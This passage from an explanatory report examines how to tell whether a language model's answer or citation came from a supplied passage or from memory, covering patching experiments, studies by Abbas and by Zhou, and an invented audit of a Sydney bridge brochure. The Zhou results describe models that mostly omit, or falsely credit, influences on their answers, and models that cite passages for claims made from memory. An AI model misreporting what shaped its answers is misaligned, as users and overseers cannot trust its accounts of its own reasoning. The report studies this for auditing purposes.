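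One important vector was at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was the same in both runs, so any difference in that vector had to come from the document. Copying it between runs could restore or disrupt the tendency to cite, apparently because it carries a signal that the document mentions the same country. Many later components also contributed, and corrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the effect. Scaling the components that promote citing by 1.2 produced over 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out.

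The vector at the answer was not among the most influential. Van Dort and Heuss take this as a sign that a process running in parallel with answering determines whether the model cites. But they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes could still overlap. The irrelevant documents also lacked both the country and the answer, so it is hard to tell which absence mattered. A document stating that Kampala is the largest city in Uganda would help to separate them, because it contains both names but does not answer the question.

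If this account is right, a token match can faithfully explain the citation while revealing little about the answer. Abbas and colleagues found that the four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same rate as for claims taken from the passages.

Automatically checking whether the cited passage supports the claim does not help much either. Abbas and colleagues argue that such checks fail because a model cites a passage that agrees with what it has written. This is a good argument about ordinary use, but it does not explain their result. The edits in their test had removed the original number from every passage, so none of the 35 claims that Qwen2.5-7B made from memory agreed with its citation. A good checker should have caught this, but theirs did little better than chance. Even a perfect checker would pass a memorised answer if the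 cited passage agreed with it.

### Asking the model

A model could instead state whether it relied on the context. Zhou and colleagues found that leading models, including the newest ones they tested, seldom do this accurately. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, Claude Opus 5.5 did not mention it in 90% of cases and GPT-6.1-sol did not in 83%. GPT-5.5 left it out in only 45% of cases, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had not changed its answer with influencing it.

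The table shows the errors of four open models before and after Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned them to report such influence correctly. The errors were measured on 105 trivia questions, each asked with a correct and a wrong suggestion.

| Model | Influence omitted: before | After | Falsely credited: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 14% | 1% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 6% | 21% | 14% |
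| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 66% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 56% | 19% | 19% | 12% |

Omissions fell sharply in all four models, but false credit rose in two. On a larger set that included questions about common misconceptions, the trained Qwen3-8B still omitted 32% of influences. Training the same model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning did not carry over to the final answer, where its balanced accuracy was 0.50 (chance), compared with 0.74 in the reasoning.

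The results for passages are more relevant to extractive question answering. Zhou and colleagues paired science questions with passages that argued for a different answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B tended to attribute its answer to the passage even when the passage had made no difference. Training raised its balanced accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

Even a perfectly accurate report of this kind would not show whether the model took an answer from the passage when it already knew that answer. By Zhou and colleagues' standard, information counts only if the model needed it, so for a well-known fact the correct report is that the model relied on nothing, even if it copied the answer from the passage. For most of the 220 known claims in Abbas and colleagues' study, the model did not need the passage but would have followed it over its own knowledge if they had disagreed, so a test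 of need and a test of which source the model follows would give opposite labels.

### An audit of one answer

In this invented example, someone gives a language model a brochure about Sydney and asks when the Harbour Bridge opened. The model correctly answers "1932". The table shows the probability of that answer and of a false alternative for several versions of the brochure.

| Version of the brochure | "1932" | "1935" |
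|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Opening sentence deleted | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 1935 in the opening sentence | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 1935 in the opening sentence and a photo caption | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Sentence and caption both deleted | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| No brochure | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 1935 in both places, but for another bridge | 0.78 | 0.04 |

If the model does not reveal probabilities, the auditor can ask each question repeatedly in separate conversations and count the answers. This is less precise, because ten identical answers in ten attempts are still compatible with a true rate of about 70%.

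The brochure contains the sentence "The Harbour Bridge opened to traffic in 1932," which shares the bridge's name and the word "opened" with the question. The auditor can conclude that the brochure supports the answer and that the sentence was available to the model. Strong attention to the sentence would add little evidence that the model used it, since an attention head can attend strongly to a passage that did not supply the answer.

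Deleting the sentence that states the fact lowers the probability of "1932" only from 0.97 to 0.95. The sentence was therefore not necessary, given everything else the model had, but the model may still have used it. If the probability had dropped to 0.2, and deleting a similar sentence had changed nothing, the auditor could conclude that the answer depended on this sentence being present.

The auditor restores the sentence but changes the year to 1935, a plausible alternative. The model still answers "1932". This result supports only the claim that changing this one sentence is not enough to change the answer. It does not establish that the model answered from memory. A switch to "1935" would have shown that the year in this sentence determines the model's answer.

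The auditor then searches the whole brochure for a second copy of the date, including headings and captions, and finds a photograph labelled "Crowds on the new Harbour Bridge, 1932". With 1935 in both places, the model answers "1935". The auditor can now conclude that the model follows the brochure when the brochure consistently gives a different year. If the model had still answered "1932", the auditor could conclude that its memory had overridden this particular false date. If the model had output both years and a warning that the brochure might be wrong, the auditor could conclude that it had processed the brochure's date and also had the correct date in memory, but not which of the two had produced the original answer.

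When the auditor asks the question without the brochure, the probability of "1932" is still 0.80, so the model knows the date. Deleting both copies of the date from the brochure gives nearly the same result, which suggests that the text contains no other copy. If the probability without the brochure had been 0.05, the auditor could have made the strongest claim, that the model got the date from the brochure.

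The auditor can report that the model would probably have answered "1932" without the brochure, and would probably have answered "1935" if the brochure had given that year throughout. Both sources gave the same year when the model produced its original answer, so both may have contributed, and these tests cannot show how much each did.

So far the auditor has tested the date but not the words that match the question. The model is very unlikely to have learned from training that the bridge opened in 1935, so when it gives that answer, the year almost certainly comes from the brochure. The auditor next leaves 1935 in both places but changes the name to the Anzac Bridge, another bridge in Sydney. The answer returns to "1932", which supports the claim that the model used the name to determine whether the date applied to the question. If the answer had stayed "1935", the model might have simply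 taken the only opening date available. Changing "to traffic" to "to the public" is a sensible control because it alters the sentence without affecting the match or the fact.

This conclusion is still about the words, not any link inside the model. To claim that a particular attention head carried the match, the auditor would have to patch that head's output from the Anzac Bridge version into the Harbour Bridge version and see whether the model stops answering "1935".
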